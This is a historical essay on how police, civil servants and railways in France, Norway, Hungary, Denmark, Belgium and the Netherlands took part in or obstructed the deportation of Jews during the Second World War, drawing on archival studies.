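Jews who escaped the roundup did so largely through their own efforts. Rumours had circulated for weeks, and in late June a Jewish resistance group distributed a leaflet urging people not to wait at home. Many men hid or left for the unoccupied zone. Women and children more often stayed, because the earlier roundups had taken only men. But some warnings came from policemen, including Théophile Larue, who alerted his Jewish neighbours and arranged their escape to the south.

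To find out how the police behaved, Joly went through about 4,000 files from the purge after the liberation, when the authorities investigated policemen accused of collaboration. He found 150 that dealt with the roundup and its aftermath. They contain policemen's explanations, statements by victims and concierges, and copies of arrest reports. The policemen were defending themselves in their explanations, and the accused were not a representative sample of the force. The arrest reports are better evidence because officers wrote them at the time.

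Joly also compared the prefecture's index with Klarsfeld's lists of deportees, which include addresses. In central Paris, police arrested 27 per cent of the foreign Jews on their lists. The rate was 36 per cent in the outlying districts and 42 per cent in the suburbs.

Differences between the commissioners account for part of the variation. Those in the 4th, 12th and 18th districts told their men to break down doors if nobody answered, and Florentin Brune, in the 20th, handed out tools to do it. The commissioners in the 8th and 10th told their teams that the job was painful and that they must obey, but should be humane. The arrest rate in the 10th was 25 per cent.

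The 2nd district had the lowest rate, 20 per cent. Its commissioner, Roger Jéhanno, had warned a German Jewish friend and urged him to alert everyone he knew. The 12th had the highest, 63 per cent. Its commissioner, a former soldier named Boris, joined the raids, urged his men on, and hit and insulted the people they arrested. At the end of the year, even Hennequin criticised Boris's lack of restraint.

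These contrasts cannot show exactly how much difference a commissioner made. Joly points out that where many Jews lived close together, they could warn and help one another, which would have lowered the arrest rate whoever was in charge. Some of the evidence for Jéhanno's help comes from statements that people wrote for his purge file in 1945. But the gap between 20 and 63 per cent is hard to explain without differences in how the police acted, and the rate in the 12th was far above the average even for the outlying districts.

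The orders on children also left room for leniency. The instruction sheet allowed children to stay if a relative who was not on the list remained in the home, but the circular issued the next day said only that children under 16 would go with their parents. Several commissioners released children to relatives, probably with their superiors' consent. They could do this without defying anyone because the two orders conflicted and they could follow the milder one.

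Most of the men still carried out their assignment. One policeman recalled in 1967 that he went home shattered and could not stop seeing a crying child. Joly believes that the police chiefs and their men were generally not militant antisemites and mostly disliked the Germans. Ideological conviction is therefore a poor explanation for the constables' conduct, though not for Boris's. Some commissioners threatened to punish men who made too few arrests, so fear for their careers may also have motivated the men, but other commissioners evidently accepted low numbers.

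### August in the unoccupied zone

Bousquet had also promised to hand over Jews from the south, where there were no German troops. Joly quotes Paxton's observation that no other government in western Europe handed over Jews from such territory. Vichy wanted to get rid of Jewish refugees and to prove to the Germans that its police were effective. In early August it began sending several thousand Jews from internment camps and foreign labour units to Drancy.

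On 26 August French police carried out a roundup across the whole zone. They were looking for 14,000 stateless Jews and their children and arrested 6,600, or 47 per cent. Bousquet had repeatedly sent the prefects severe circulars beforehand. On 30 August he demanded still harsher measures from the regional prefects, according to the *List of Documents* in a source collection published by De Gruyter.

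Some prefects disobeyed him. They released war veterans, or children whose names relief organisations had given them. Of the 6,600, 5,300 went to Drancy, and Joly describes the other 1,300 as temporarily saved. A prefect in the south had more power than a Paris commissioner and no German office above him. Both the pressure to make arrests and any risk in ignoring it came from his own government.

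In August, Oberg granted Bousquet the general police agreement he had been seeking. It formalised the cooperation they had begun in July and strengthened joint work against the resistance. Bousquet's main gain was recognition that French police in the occupied zone could act under their own command. But although he had insisted in July on choosing which Jews to arrest, his agreements with Oberg required the French police to arrest whichever groups of foreign Jews the Germans named next. On 5 November the Paris police arrested more than a thousand Greek Jews, and Bousquet received official congratulations.

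By then Vichy had become less willing to cooperate. Catholic bishops had publicly protested the arrests in the south, and on 2 September Laval asked Oberg to stop pressing for more Jews from there for the time being.

### Foreign Jews in exchange for French ones?

Pétain's defenders later argued that Vichy had sacrificed foreign Jews to save French ones. This distinction made the arrests easier to order, because Pétain thought it fair and expected the public to understand it. It probably also made the arrests easier to carry out, because the Paris police routinely checked and detained foreigners. A constable with a card for a stateless Pole could see the arrest as a stricter version of something he already did.

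The argument is much weaker as an account of what Vichy was trying to achieve. About 8,000 of the 10,000 children on the arrest cards were French. The police arrested more than 3,000 of these French children, and the Germans then deported them. Joly writes that Vichy sacrificed more French Jews that July than at any other time. The Germans had given Vichy only a postponement in return for the foreign Jews. Joly and the historian Jacques Semelin have found no archival evidence that handing over foreign Jews saved French ones.

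The writer Paul Morand noted in his wartime diary that Bousquet boasted of having "liquidated" 13,000 Jews, which suggests that Bousquet did not regard the roundup as a painful sacrifice. French authorities did not indict him for his part in the deportations until 1991.

Joly thinks Laval and Bousquet cooperated because they expected Germany to win, wanted to be rid of stateless Jews and hoped to gain independence for their police. In August 1943, when a German victory looked much less likely, Laval refused to strip recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship, a step that would have exposed them to mass arrest, and he came to no harm for refusing.

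## How did police in Norway and Hungary arrest Jews so quickly?

The chief of the Norwegian State Police received the order to remove the country's Jews on 24 November 1942, and two days later a ship left Oslo with about 530 of them on board. The Paris police had had two weeks between Bousquet's agreement with the Germans and the Vel d'Hiv roundup. Hungary had far more Jews, and in 1944 its gendarmerie and police put more than 430,000 people on trains in eight weeks. In both countries, as in France, the police took their orders from a native government that was itself hostile to Jews.

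### The stamp and the questionnaire

After Terboven dismissed the Administrative Council in September 1940, he gave the ministries to members of Nasjonal Samling (NS), the Norwegian Nazi party. Its leader, Vidkun Quisling, became head of government on 1 February 1942. Most civil servants kept their jobs under the new ministers.

According to Schwaller's *On Board towards Death* (2013), Heinrich Fehlis, the head of the Sipo-SD in Norway, told the Norwegian police minister in October 1941 that Jews' identity papers should carry a J. In *Jewish persecution during World War II*, Søbye used the files to trace the office work that followed. An official sketched three sizes of J on the back of a desk calendar page, and the Ministry of Police chose the smallest, two centimetres high. It ordered 700 rubber stamps from an Oslo firm at 0.67 kroner each and asked the finance ministry to cover the bill.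 The stamps then went by post to every police and sheriff's office in the country.

From early 1942, Jews in Norway had to take their papers to the police to be stamped with a J. Everyone with the stamp then had to fill out a questionnaire, "Jews in Norway", in triplicate. One copy stayed with the local police, one went to the chief of the security police and one went to the statistics office of NS. The police minister, Jonas Lie, had added questions about "Jewish criminality" to the draft, according to Mendelsohn's *Actions against the Jews in Norway during the War*. NS statisticians counted 1,419 "pure Jews" from the completed forms.

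By the autumn many of the addresses were out of date. A man who took part in the October arrests reported that the police had to turn to the municipal population registers, "and we used them extensively".

The Central Bureau of Statistics helped set up the population registers, although it had no NS members. In February 1942 the German police proposed that every municipality should keep a register, and openly said that they wanted to watch people's movements. In its professional advice, the bureau asked for the registers to include births, deaths and marriages as well, and for very detailed rules because small municipalities would lack trained staff. Its director, Gunnar Jahn, belonged to a resistance group and later spent months in prison for supporting the resistance. In November 1942, the month of the first deportations, he and a colleague sent guidelines to the new registrars.

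Statistics Norway's *The persecution of Jews in Norway during World War 2* maintains that the deportations relied mainly on lists from the police and the NS statistics office. This is compatible with Søbye's evidence that forty-nine towns had registers before 1942, so the police could probably have found most addresses without the bureau's help. But the bureau's advice is still a clear example of routine compliance, because people who opposed the occupier improved one of his tools out of concern for good registers.

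Leif Konstad, the head of the passport office, had seen the danger much earlier. Although he was notorious for his strictness towards refugees, he handed the refugee register to a Labour Party official when the Germans invaded in April 1940, and the official buried it.

### The arrests in Norway

On 22 October 1942 a man guiding ten Jews to Sweden shot a Nazi police officer on a train. Mendelsohn thinks this gave the Germans the excuse they were looking for, if they needed one. Two days later Quisling's government issued a law that allowed the police to detain anyone suspected of intending acts against the state or the people. The law did not use the word "Jew". It extended a 1941 decree that relied on a section of the criminal code about measures against alcoholics and the mentally ill.

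Karl Marthinsen led the State Police, the regime's political police. On 25 October he ordered police headquarters throughout the country to arrest all male Jews over 15. The police began at six the next morning, and each patrol had a list of ten names. If a man was out, they returned at eight, ten and in the evening, and they were to repeat this two days later. The men they arrested had to sign a declaration giving up everything they owned. The law confiscating Jewish property came into force later that morning. Jewish women had to report to a police station every day, according to Humanity in Action.

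The Germans decided to deport the Jews, but Fehlis reported that the Norwegian State Police had planned and carried out the October arrests. The police sent 336 men to Berg, a Norwegian-run camp.

In Oslo the police caught only about half of the Jewish men. Many had gone into hiding, and others were in hospital. Olsen (2022) estimates in *Jødene som ble innlagt i sykehus for å unngå deportasjon* that Norwegian hospitals admitted about 150 Jews between October 1942 and January 1943 to save them from arrest, mostly with false or exaggerated diagnoses. At least sixteen of them entered hospital on 26 October itself.

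The chapter *Et dødelig spill mellom jøder og Statspolitiet* in the same book describes how the State Police tried to get these patients back. They made doctors fill out a form on each Jewish patient, and Olsen found 43 of these forms in the archives. Twenty-four of the patients escaped to Sweden. The police took twelve others from their beds for deportation, and none of them survived. The police also told hospitals to lock up Jewish patients' clothes. A senior nurse at Ullevål hospital in Oslo did so, but told the police that the hospital was not a prison and that patients could walk around freely. A constable who went there to count the Jewish patients faced about 4,000 index cards, and he suspected the staff of shielding the patients. The State Police were good at raids but had much more trouble when the people who kept the files would not help.

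The arrest of the women and children depended on a ship. The German police in Oslo told Berlin only on the night of 24 November that the navy had suddenly found one. Berlin replied the next afternoon, urging them to use it as fully as possible. Meanwhile, the Sipo-SD's official for Jewish affairs in Oslo had ordered Marthinsen to remove everyone whose papers carried a J.

Knut Rød, a State Police inspector whom Norwegian courts later acquitted, directed the arrests in Oslo. Schwaller puts the force at 300 armed men, made up of State Police, a hundred men from the security police, sixty detectives, sixty members of the Hird (the NS stormtroopers) and thirty men from a Norwegian SS battalion. The Hird men received 20 kroner each. DÖW's *Deportation and Murder* reports that the authorities confiscated taxis in the city for the operation. Søbye, however, writes that 300 policemen, 100 taxis and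 several buses were used in the October arrests, so one of these accounts may have confused the two dates. A fellow resident of an Oslo hostel remembered that two Norwegian policemen quietly took away Ruth Maier, a young refugee.

The Germans reported 532 people on board the ship, the *Donau*, but their list has 531 names and includes two people twice. The Norwegian Royal Court's *A dark day in Norwegian history* (2017) gives the number as 529, of whom nine returned. The *Donau* reached Stettin after 92 hours, and the prisoners went on to Auschwitz by train. The SS admitted fewer than 200 men to the camp as workers and murdered the others on arrival. On the day the ship sailed, Quisling's ministers put aside a planned law on Jews and discussed working hours over Christmas, according to Science Norway's *As Norwegian Jews were being deported, the Quisling government discussed working hours*.

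Another ship, the *Monte Rosa*, took 26 Jews on the same day, and the *Gotenland* took 158 in February 1943. In all, the Germans deported about 770 people from Norway. Mendelsohn counts 25 survivors, while the Norwegian Ministry of Justice's *Historical and moral settlement of the Jewish minority during World War II* (1998) gives 30. But between 1,100 and 1,200 of the country's roughly 2,100 Jews escaped to Sweden. The police had worked quickly but not thoroughly, and the month between the two sets of arrests gave families time to leave.

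### Party policy and ordinary police work

Schwaller argues that the Norwegian government did more than comply, and he rejects the view that Germans made the plan and Norwegians carried it out. He points out that Quisling's government issued the confiscation law without Terboven's knowledge, and that only NS leaders wanted to register people with one or two Jewish grandparents.

The documents Mendelsohn used make the government look somewhat less independent. Terboven's office had drafted its own ordinance in July to seize the property of German Jews in Norway. It also wanted to revive an old constitutional ban on Jews entering the country, but preferred to let Norwegians take official responsibility. Quisling's government restored the ban in March 1942.

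Norway's registration law of November 1942 reflected both party zeal and routine work. After the war, a division head at the interior ministry said that the Germans had supplied a proposal, which the ministry translated and reviewed for legal problems. But the finished law treated people of partly Jewish descent more strictly than the German rules did. It also covered foreign citizens, which caused difficulties for the German foreign ministry.

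Ideology probably explains the core of the police operation better than routine does. The State Police had about 150 men, all of them NS members, and the Hird and SS men were also party activists. Ideology is a weaker explanation for the detectives, the provincial policemen who received Marthinsen's telegram and the sheriffs who stamped the papers. Schwaller writes that the auxiliaries were enthusiastic and that disobedience was the exception. But one would also expect disobedience to be rare among men doing a job they disliked, and a few policemen did warn families. Enthusiasm would be stronger evidence of ideology, but most of his evidence for it concerns NS members.

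### Hungary before and after March 1944

Hungary had persecuted its Jews long before the German army arrived. Laws passed in 1938 and 1939 limited the share of Jews in the professions and business, and a 1941 law banned marriage between Jews and non-Jews. The army forced Jewish men into unarmed labour units, where tens of thousands died. In 1941 the authorities also expelled about 18,000 Jews, whom they regarded as foreigners, to German-occupied Ukraine, where the SS and German police murdered most of them.

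But Hungary's government refused German requests to deport the rest. In early 1944 some 750,000 people whom Hungarian law classed as Jews were still alive there, the largest Jewish population left in German-dominated Europe.

Hitler suspected that Hungary was looking for a way out of the war, and German troops occupied it on 19 March. The regent, Horthy, made Döme Sztójay, his envoy in Berlin, prime minister. The new interior minister, Andor Jaross, had two state secretaries, László Endre and László Baky, both committed antisemites. Baky, a former gendarmerie officer, now had authority over the force. Horthy let the government act as it chose in Jewish matters and issue its decrees without him.

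Eichmann moved to Budapest with a staff of 150 to 200, including drivers, guards and typists. That was about one person for every 4,000 Jews. The Hungarian gendarmerie had about 20,000 men, and the towns had their own police.

### From the ministry to the brickyard

On 7 April Baky signed a secret instruction to the county and municipal authorities, the police and the gendarmerie. In it he announced that the government would soon rid the country of Jews, and ordered the authorities to bring them to assembly camps, region by region, regardless of sex or age. Hungarian police and gendarmes would make the arrests, with German security police present as advisers. Meanwhile, mayors and village notaries had Jewish communities draw up lists of their members.

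Before each stage, ministry officials met local prefects (the government's representatives in the counties), mayors and police commanders to settle the details. The government had replaced many of the prefects, but most of their staff stayed. Mayors now had to choose a site for the ghetto, arrange food and water, and have officials seal and inventory the empty homes.

Hungarian gendarmes began moving Jews into ghettos in the north-east on 16 April, but the government did not publish a decree authorising local officials to do this until the 28th. As in Norway, the police started before part of the legal basis was in place.

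In the villages, gendarmes woke families early in the morning, gave them a short time to pack and took them to a synagogue or school. From there the families went to a larger town, often to a brickyard with little shelter. Gendarmes beat and tortured people they suspected of hiding valuables, and local midwives searched the women. A few weeks later, the gendarmes loaded the families into freight cars, about seventy people to a car, and escorted the trains to Kassa (now Košice in Slovakia), where German guards took over.

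Eichmann's staff and the interior ministry divided the country into six zones and emptied them in turn. They began in the east, where the Soviet army was approaching, and left Budapest until last. Edmund Veesenmayer, Hitler's plenipotentiary in Hungary, reported the results to Berlin:

| Zones | Area | Deportations in 1944 | Trains | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | North-east and northern Transylvania | 15 May – 7 June | 92 | 289,357 |
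| III | Northern Hungary | 11–16 June | 23 | 50,805 |
| IV | South-east | 25–28 June | 14 | 41,499 |
| V and VI | West, and the outskirts of Budapest | 4–9 July | 18 | 55,741 |
| Total | | | 147 | 437,402 |

László Ferenczy, the gendarmerie officer who worked with Eichmann, gave a slightly lower total of 434,351. Nearly all the trains went to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered most of the people on arrival. About 15,000 people went to Austria as forced labourers instead, and most of them survived.

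In April, Veesenmayer expected to deport 3,000 people a day, but from mid-May the usual rate was about 12,000. Eichmann's office could order trains, but it needed the Hungarian authorities to round people up fast enough to fill them.

Endre and Baky, the men at the top, wanted the Jews gone and used the German occupation to achieve it. Some gendarmes tortured people for their jewellery. Routine compliance describes neither group, but it better fits the notaries, clerks and many of the mayors. Their orders came from their own ministry through the usual channels, under the same head of state as before, and followed six years of anti-Jewish legislation. An official who had spent those years checking Jewish ancestry for business licences faced a smaller change in duties than a Dutch clerk did in 1941.

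Self-interest also makes the officials' motives harder to determine. The deportations left homes, shops and professional practices without owners, and local authorities helped decide who got them. Neighbours and officials applied for Jewish flats, sometimes before the trains had left. An official who disliked the deportations could still benefit from them, so his compliance does not show whether he acted from duty, greed or conviction.

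### Horthy's halt

By early July Horthy had several reasons to reconsider the deportations. The Pope, President Roosevelt and the king of Sweden had appealed to him, and a report by two prisoners who had escaped from Auschwitz was circulating in Budapest. The Allies had landed in Normandy, and American aircraft bombed the city on 2 July. Baky had also brought several thousand gendarmes to the capital to prepare for the deportation of its Jews, and Horthy suspected that he would use them for a coup.

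Horthy called in an armoured unit under Colonel Ferenc Koszorús, which made the gendarmes leave Budapest. On 6–7 July he ordered an end to the deportations. Despite the order, the gendarmes kept sending trains from the outskirts for two or three more days. When the trains stopped, about 200,000 Jews were still in Budapest.

Eichmann and the German army were still in Hungary. On 14 July he tried to send a train from Kistarcsa, an internment camp near the capital, but the Jewish Council alerted Horthy, who had it turned back. Five days later Eichmann kept the council's members in his office all day while SS men took about 1,200 prisoners from the camp. A second train left the camp at Sárvár on 24 July with about 1,500 people. The two trains together carried fewer people than one ordinary train in May, and their passengers were already interned when the SS came for them.

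This is strong evidence that the mass deportations needed Hungarian manpower and Horthy's consent. It also weakens the claim that he was powerless in the spring, although refusing would have been riskier then. In March the Germans had just occupied Hungary and were threatening to treat it as an enemy. By July they were retreating on two fronts and could not easily spare troops for a confrontation in Budapest.

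The Germans needed Horthy's consent only as long as they preferred to keep him in office. On 15 October 1944, after he announced an armistice with the Soviet Union, they forced him out and put the Arrow Cross, the Hungarian fascist party, in power. In November, Hungarian gendarmes and Arrow Cross men marched tens of thousands of Budapest's Jews towards the Austrian border.

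## Did cooperation protect the Jews of Denmark?

About 98 per cent of the Jews of Denmark survived the war, according to *Denmark and the Holocaust* (Jensen and Jensen, 2003). Horthy had prevented the deportation of the Jews of Budapest by withdrawing his consent, but Denmark is the best case for the opposite claim, that officials protect people by cooperating. Its politicians worked with the Germans from the first day of the occupation, and its civil servants continued to do so after the politicians stopped.

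### What the government kept and what it gave up

The Danish justice ministry's *Fem mørke år fyldt med moralske dilemmaer* (2023) describes the bargain of April 1940, under which Germany would respect Danish sovereignty, with necessary "modifications", and Denmark would accept the German presence. The Danes wanted to save lives, and the Germans wanted a quiet country that tied down as few of their men as possible.

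Denmark kept its institutions, including at first its army, and held a parliamentary election in March 1943. The Germans could overrule the government on anything that mattered enough to them, but they knew doing so would have consequences.

The government made large concessions in return. It let Danish volunteers form a corps to fight the Soviet Union under German command, and it joined Germany's pact against communism. In the summer of 1941 the Germans demanded the arrest of 66 named communists. Danish police arrested 339, according to the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper. The newspaper is sympathetic to communists, but Aarhus University also writes that the police detained many more people than the Germans had demanded.

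Nevington War Museum's *Collaborationist Government* gives the same total and adds that the police used secret registers. The police sent 246 of the prisoners, including three members of parliament, to a camp at Horserød, north of Copenhagen. On 22 August parliament banned the Communist Party. The arrests and the ban violated the constitution.

The same government made clear early on that it would not pass anti-Jewish laws, and in this case the constitution mattered. Jewish Virtual Library's *Report on the Situation of Danish Jewry and Public Opinion* (1943) contains a warning to Berlin from Werner Best, the SS officer who had represented Germany in Copenhagen since November 1942. He wrote that Danes saw the Jewish question above all as a legal and constitutional matter, and would regard a German demand for special treatment of Jewish citizens as an attack on the equality of all Danes before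 the law.

Politics, rather than legalism, explains why the government upheld the constitution for Jews but broke it for communists. The main parties had treated communists as enemies of the state throughout the 1930s, whereas most Danes considered the country's roughly 8,000 Jews part of Danish society.

German diplomats had their own reasons not to demand anti-Jewish laws. Michael Mogensen explains in his chapter on the rescue in Jensen and Jensen's book that they expected the Danish government to resign over such laws. A resignation would have endangered food deliveries and the propaganda value of a peaceful occupation. The German foreign ministry might also have lost its control of Denmark, which rested on the country's formal sovereignty. The diplomats therefore kept the subject out of their dealings with the Danes, and Danish clerks did not have to register Jews or stamp their cards.

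Foreign Jews had much less protection. Before the war, Denmark kept the number of Jewish refugees below a thousand, apart from young people with temporary permits, and between 1940 and 1943 it expelled 21 to Germany, most of whom did not survive. Jewish citizens also faced some discrimination. In November 1942 the prime minister, Erik Scavenius, told his cabinet that he opposed promoting Jews or letting them appear prominently in public. German anti-Jewish policy also reached Danish business through trade, the subject of Bjerre's thesis *Excluding the Jews*.

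### The break of August 1943

The cooperation policy collapsed over how to deal with resistance, not over the Jews. After the German defeats in Russia and Africa, sabotage and strikes spread through Denmark. On 28 August 1943 the Germans demanded martial law, a curfew, special courts and the death penalty, and the Danish government refused. The next morning the German commander, General Hermann von Hanneken, took over executive power.

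The permanent secretaries, the highest civil servants in the Danish ministries, now ran the administration without ministers. Nils Svenningsen of the foreign ministry spoke for them to the Germans. The courts and the police remained in place, so much of the old cooperation continued under unelected officials.

On 8 September Best reversed his April advice. In *Best Proposes the Persecution and Deportation of Danish Jews* (Best 1943), he asked Berlin to deal with "the problems of the Jews and the Freemasons" while the state of emergency lasted. *A naval history footnote to the deportation of the Danish Jews* (Harder) connects this to the government's resignation. The Germans had probably held back to avoid friction and unrest, and Best decided it was time to act once the government had gone.

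Mogensen thinks Best expected the deportation to happen anyway and wanted it done while the army was in charge, so that the Danes would not hold him mainly responsible. Best would also get more policemen. Hitler gave the order within days. A memorandum of 23 September, *Ribbentrop to Hitler Concerning Deportation of Danish Jews* (1943), passed on Best's request for fifty more security policemen and a ship for at least 5,000 people. The Germans still had no official list of Jews. On 17 September German police searched the offices of the Jewish community, presumably for the names and addresses that a Dutch town hall would have had on file.

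### The internment plan

When leaders of the Jewish community visited Svenningsen on 25 September, he advised against a mass departure. This fit the approach that had worked for three years, which was to stay quiet and give the Germans no pretext, but following his advice a week later would have been disastrous.

*Oktober '43*, Jerichow's collection of documents from the time, includes a record from 29 September of the permanent secretaries refusing to take part in an operation against the Jews. But in the last days before the raid, they also discussed whether Danish authorities should intern the Jews to prevent their deportation. Danish officials suggested to Jewish leaders that Jews accept internment voluntarily. A Swedish diplomat reported another Danish proposal, to intern them in Sweden.

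The case for interning the Jews in Denmark was serious. On 29 September Sweden had not yet publicly offered to take them all, and nobody could foresee that thousands would escape there by sea. German police were arriving in large numbers. If the choice was between a camp with Danish guards and deportation to the east, an official who cared about the Jews could reasonably prefer the camp.

The plan to intern the Jews depended on the Germans leaving the camp alone, and the permanent secretaries already had reason to doubt that they would. The Danish state had imprisoned the communists at Horserød in 1941. In 1943 the Germans moved about half of them to the Stutthof concentration camp, where 22 died, and in October of that year they were using Horserød to hold the Jews they caught. Westerbork had also begun as a refugee camp under Dutch control before the Germans took it over. Interning the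 Jews would also have required Danish officials to draw up the list that the Germans lacked, and Danish police to gather thousands of people in a few places.

The raid came before Danish authorities had interned anyone. Their plan is a clear example of the lesser-evil argument, because well-meaning officials considered interning Jews, the first step in a deportation, in the hope of preventing their removal from the country. Given how the escape turned out, the Jews were much better off not being interned.

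### The raid and the crossing

Best told Georg Duckwitz, the German shipping attaché in Copenhagen, when the raid would take place. On 28 September Duckwitz warned his contacts among the Danish Social Democrats, and the news soon reached much of the Jewish population. Most families had left home by the time the Germans came.

On the night of 1–2 October about 1,800 German policemen went out in groups, many with Danish Nazis as guides. They had orders not to break into homes, though some did. They caught 284 people in the whole country. Their commander, General von Heimburg, wrote the next day that the result was nil.

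The first 500 to 600 refugees had reached Sweden by the evening of 2 October, when Swedish radio announced that the country would receive all Jews from Denmark. Swedish patrol boats then waited off the harbours with their lanterns lit. Fishing boats made most of the 600 to 700 crossings, and about 2,500 people crossed on 8 and 9 October alone.

At the peak, the passage cost an average of 2,000 kroner per person, when an industrial worker earned about two kroner an hour. Helpers raised around half of the money so that poorer refugees could also leave. Mogensen accepts that some skippers profited, but points out that they risked hitting mines and losing their boats.

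The Danish coastguard could have stopped much of this. It had more than a thousand men along the coast, and the cooperation policy had tasked them with preventing illegal departures. Many looked away, and others helped. Mogensen writes that if they had worked with the Germans, transports from the harbours would have been practically impossible.

The record of the Danish police is more mixed. Jerichow includes a report from 30 September on police arresting Jews who were trying to flee, and another from 4 October on the Aarhus police helping the Gestapo. But in mid-October, the Gestapo arrested two Jewish families in Aalborg and handed them to the Danish police for trying to leave illegally, and both families then escaped. At least one family was in Sweden within days.

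According to a 1943 JTA wire report, *Jews in Denmark Committing Suicide; Germany Remains “unmoved,” Berlin Says*, Danish policemen who had escaped to Sweden said the Germans had disarmed them for refusing to help round up Jews. They were describing their own conduct, and nothing else confirms their story. But Danish police did not have to make the arrests on the night of the raid, unlike police in Paris or Oslo.

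The Germans deported 474 Jews from Denmark, all to the Theresienstadt ghetto in occupied Czechoslovakia, where 53 died. More than thirty others died during the escape, mostly by drowning or suicide. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts the number deported at 470 and says a Scandinavian rescue convoy brought out 423 survivors in April 1945.

### Why so many survived

Cooperation clearly protected Jews until August 1943, because the Germans did not want to lose it and believed that the government would resign over anti-Jewish laws. This is the best evidence anywhere for staying in office, but it supports staying only if officials refuse the first anti-Jewish measure, as the Danish government did. Most officials did not follow that policy. In Belgium, they declined to write the anti-Jewish orders but then applied them. If the Danish government had not refused, its officials would probably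 have registered Jews as efficiently as they imprisoned 339 communists.

The policy also helped the German war effort. Danish farms helped to feed Germany, and because Denmark was quiet, Germany could use its troops elsewhere. Anyone who credits cooperation with saving the Jews also has to take into account this help to Germany and the communists who died at Stutthof.

Cooperation also did some good after August. The Gestapo arrested 57 helpers in October and handed them over to the Danish authorities. The maximum sentence was three months in a Danish prison, and most of the 57 received little or no punishment. Danish officials also kept pressing Berlin about the people in Theresienstadt. In November Eichmann promised Best that none of them would go on to the extermination camps, although Himmler may have had his own reasons for keeping them alive.

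Sweden's closeness and the small number of Jews in Denmark made the rescue possible, but they do not explain why Denmark did so much better than Norway. Norway also borders Sweden and had only about a quarter as many Jews, yet the Germans deported more than a third of them, compared with about 6 per cent in Denmark. In Norway, however, the police had already registered the Jews, and most of the deportations took place almost a year before the Danish raid. The short crossing to Sweden also limits what the Danish case can show about the effect of officials staying in office. Even if Dutch officials had delayed the persecution just as long, the Jews of Amsterdam would have had no neutral coast a few miles away.

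The Germans also made little effort to stop the escape. Their navy had moved its patrol boat crews to minesweeping on 1 October, and it caught no boats carrying Jews at sea. At least 1,300 German uniformed police were in Copenhagen during the main weeks of the escape, but they carried out no systematic search after the first night. Hans Juhl, a Gestapo officer working around Elsinore with a handful of men, made most of the later arrests. With the help of soldiers, he found 85 people in the church attic at Gilleleje. Mogensen concludes that the Germans could have seized many more people with fairly limited means.

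On 4 October Svenningsen told Best that the permanent secretaries were outraged but would probably stay in office if there were no extreme new measures. Best replied that he did not regret that some Jews had reached Sweden. The next day he cabled Berlin that the goal had been to rid Denmark of Jews, not to conduct a successful "headhunt". Keren-Carmel therefore attributes the rescue's success to the cooperative relationship between Denmark and Germany.

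If she is right, the permanent secretaries helped to save people in October simply by being useful to Best. But the same officials were already running the ministries when he proposed the deportation less than a month earlier, and their usefulness did not stop him. It gave him a reason to let people escape, and he may also have been thinking of how he would fare after a German defeat.

The timing of the raid probably mattered as much as any of this. Mogensen argues that before 1943 the coastguard and the public would have helped less, and Sweden would have been less willing to take in thousands of refugees. This supports the policy of cooperating to gain time, which the Danish government followed for more than three years. But he also thinks the coastguards helped because that policy had broken down on 29 August. If the ministers had accepted the German ultimatum in order to keep their posts,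 the coastguards might have gone on doing their job instead of helping the refugees.

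## How did railways carry deportees, and how have they answered for it?

Railway workers in the Netherlands, Belgium and France kept doing their jobs, whereas the Danish coastguards helped refugees mostly by neglecting theirs. Dutch Railways (NS), the Belgian SNCB and the French SNCF carried Jews to the transit camps and then towards the German border.

### From the camp to the border

*La SNCB et les déportations* (Wouters, 2023), an inquiry for the Belgian Senate, describes how the Germans arranged a deportation train out of Mechelen. When the camp had enough prisoners, its staff told the Jewish section of the Sipo-SD in Brussels. The section had Berlin confirm a departure date, then ordered a special train from the German railway directorate in Brussels. The SNCB provided the train and the crew, and fifteen to twenty German policemen guarded the prisoners.

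The first nineteen transports used third-class carriages with seats and windows. After more than 300 escapes, the Germans switched to freight wagons. At first the prisoners had to walk or ride in lorries to a nearby station. The Sipo-SD found this inefficient and eventually told the SNCB to park the trains beside the barracks.

On 19 April 1943 three young resisters stopped the twentieth transport and freed 17 people. Another 219 jumped from the train afterwards. The attack produced more paperwork than usual, including the names of the Belgian crew. One driver took the train out of the Mechelen area, and another, Albert Dumon, drove it from Tienen to Tongeren. When Van Doorslaer and colleagues reported in 2007, there was direct proof of Belgian crews for only one of the 28 convoys.

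Later research has added strong indirect evidence for the rest. From early 1941 the SNCB ran all rail traffic for the Germans with its own rolling stock and staff. In *Belgium's state-owned railway shines light on Holocaust role* (Mohamed, 2026), Wouters said that Belgian crews drove the deportation trains as far as the German border.

Little is known about what the drivers thought. An interviewer who questioned Dumon in 1976 treated him as someone who had helped the resistance by driving slowly, and did not ask whether Dumon had driven other deportation trains or could have refused.

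The managers left little record of their views either. According to the magazine The Low Countries, the deportation trains ran outside the regular timetable and never came up in the permanent committee of the SNCB's board. Managers saw them as a small part of the military services they had accepted as inevitable in 1940, and presumably learned of them only later, according to the magazine. They probably knew by April 1943, because the company's accident report on the twentieth convoy called it a "transport of Jews" and was in a file with a note to the director-general, Narcisse Rulot. Eight more convoys followed, carrying more than 5,600 people.

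The Dutch directors had more say over their railway, Nederlandse Spoorwegen (NS). In May 1940 they offered the Germans "loyal" cooperation so they could keep running it themselves, according to *Beladen transport* (Savenije and Vastenhout, 2022), a preliminary study for the Dutch war research institute NIOD. A German railway official later noted that NS, unlike the French and Belgian companies, had promised to operate under its own responsibility.

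NS carried deportees on both ordinary and special trains, but its annual reports and the minutes of its directors' meetings do not mention this. The surviving files are too incomplete to show who decided what, so the omission could reflect indifference, caution or lost documents. Other anti-Jewish measures do appear in the records. NS stopped working with Jewish firms, and its staff discussed whether Jewish passengers needed separate waiting rooms.

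In France, the Germans and Vichy chose the type of wagon, set the number of people in each, and provided the armed guards. French crews drove the trains from the Paris area to the border of annexed Lorraine, where German crews took over. From 1942 the Germans deliberately reduced SNCF's autonomy, which caused much friction with the company.

### Who paid

NS invoiced the occupier for the transports. It received an estimated €2.5 million, according to DutchNews' *Dutch railway to pay ‘tens of millions’ to Holocaust victims* (2019). In France, an administrative court later found that SNCF had billed the state third-class fares for journeys in freight wagons and had kept asking for payment after the liberation.

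The Belgian payments are harder to interpret. The Germans paid through a state-controlled travel agency, the Mitteleuropäisches Reisebüro. According to Belga News Agency's *Belgian railways made millions from wartime deportations, report reveals*, the SNCB received more than 50 million Belgian francs from Germany. Wouters told Belga that there was "actually no doubt" that some of this money paid for deportation trains.

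The headline overstates the evidence, because nobody has matched a payment to a particular train. The payments also rose sharply between 1941 and 1942 and then declined, but the first train to Auschwitz left in August 1942. Much of the money must have been for other traffic, such as transporting Belgian workers to Germany.

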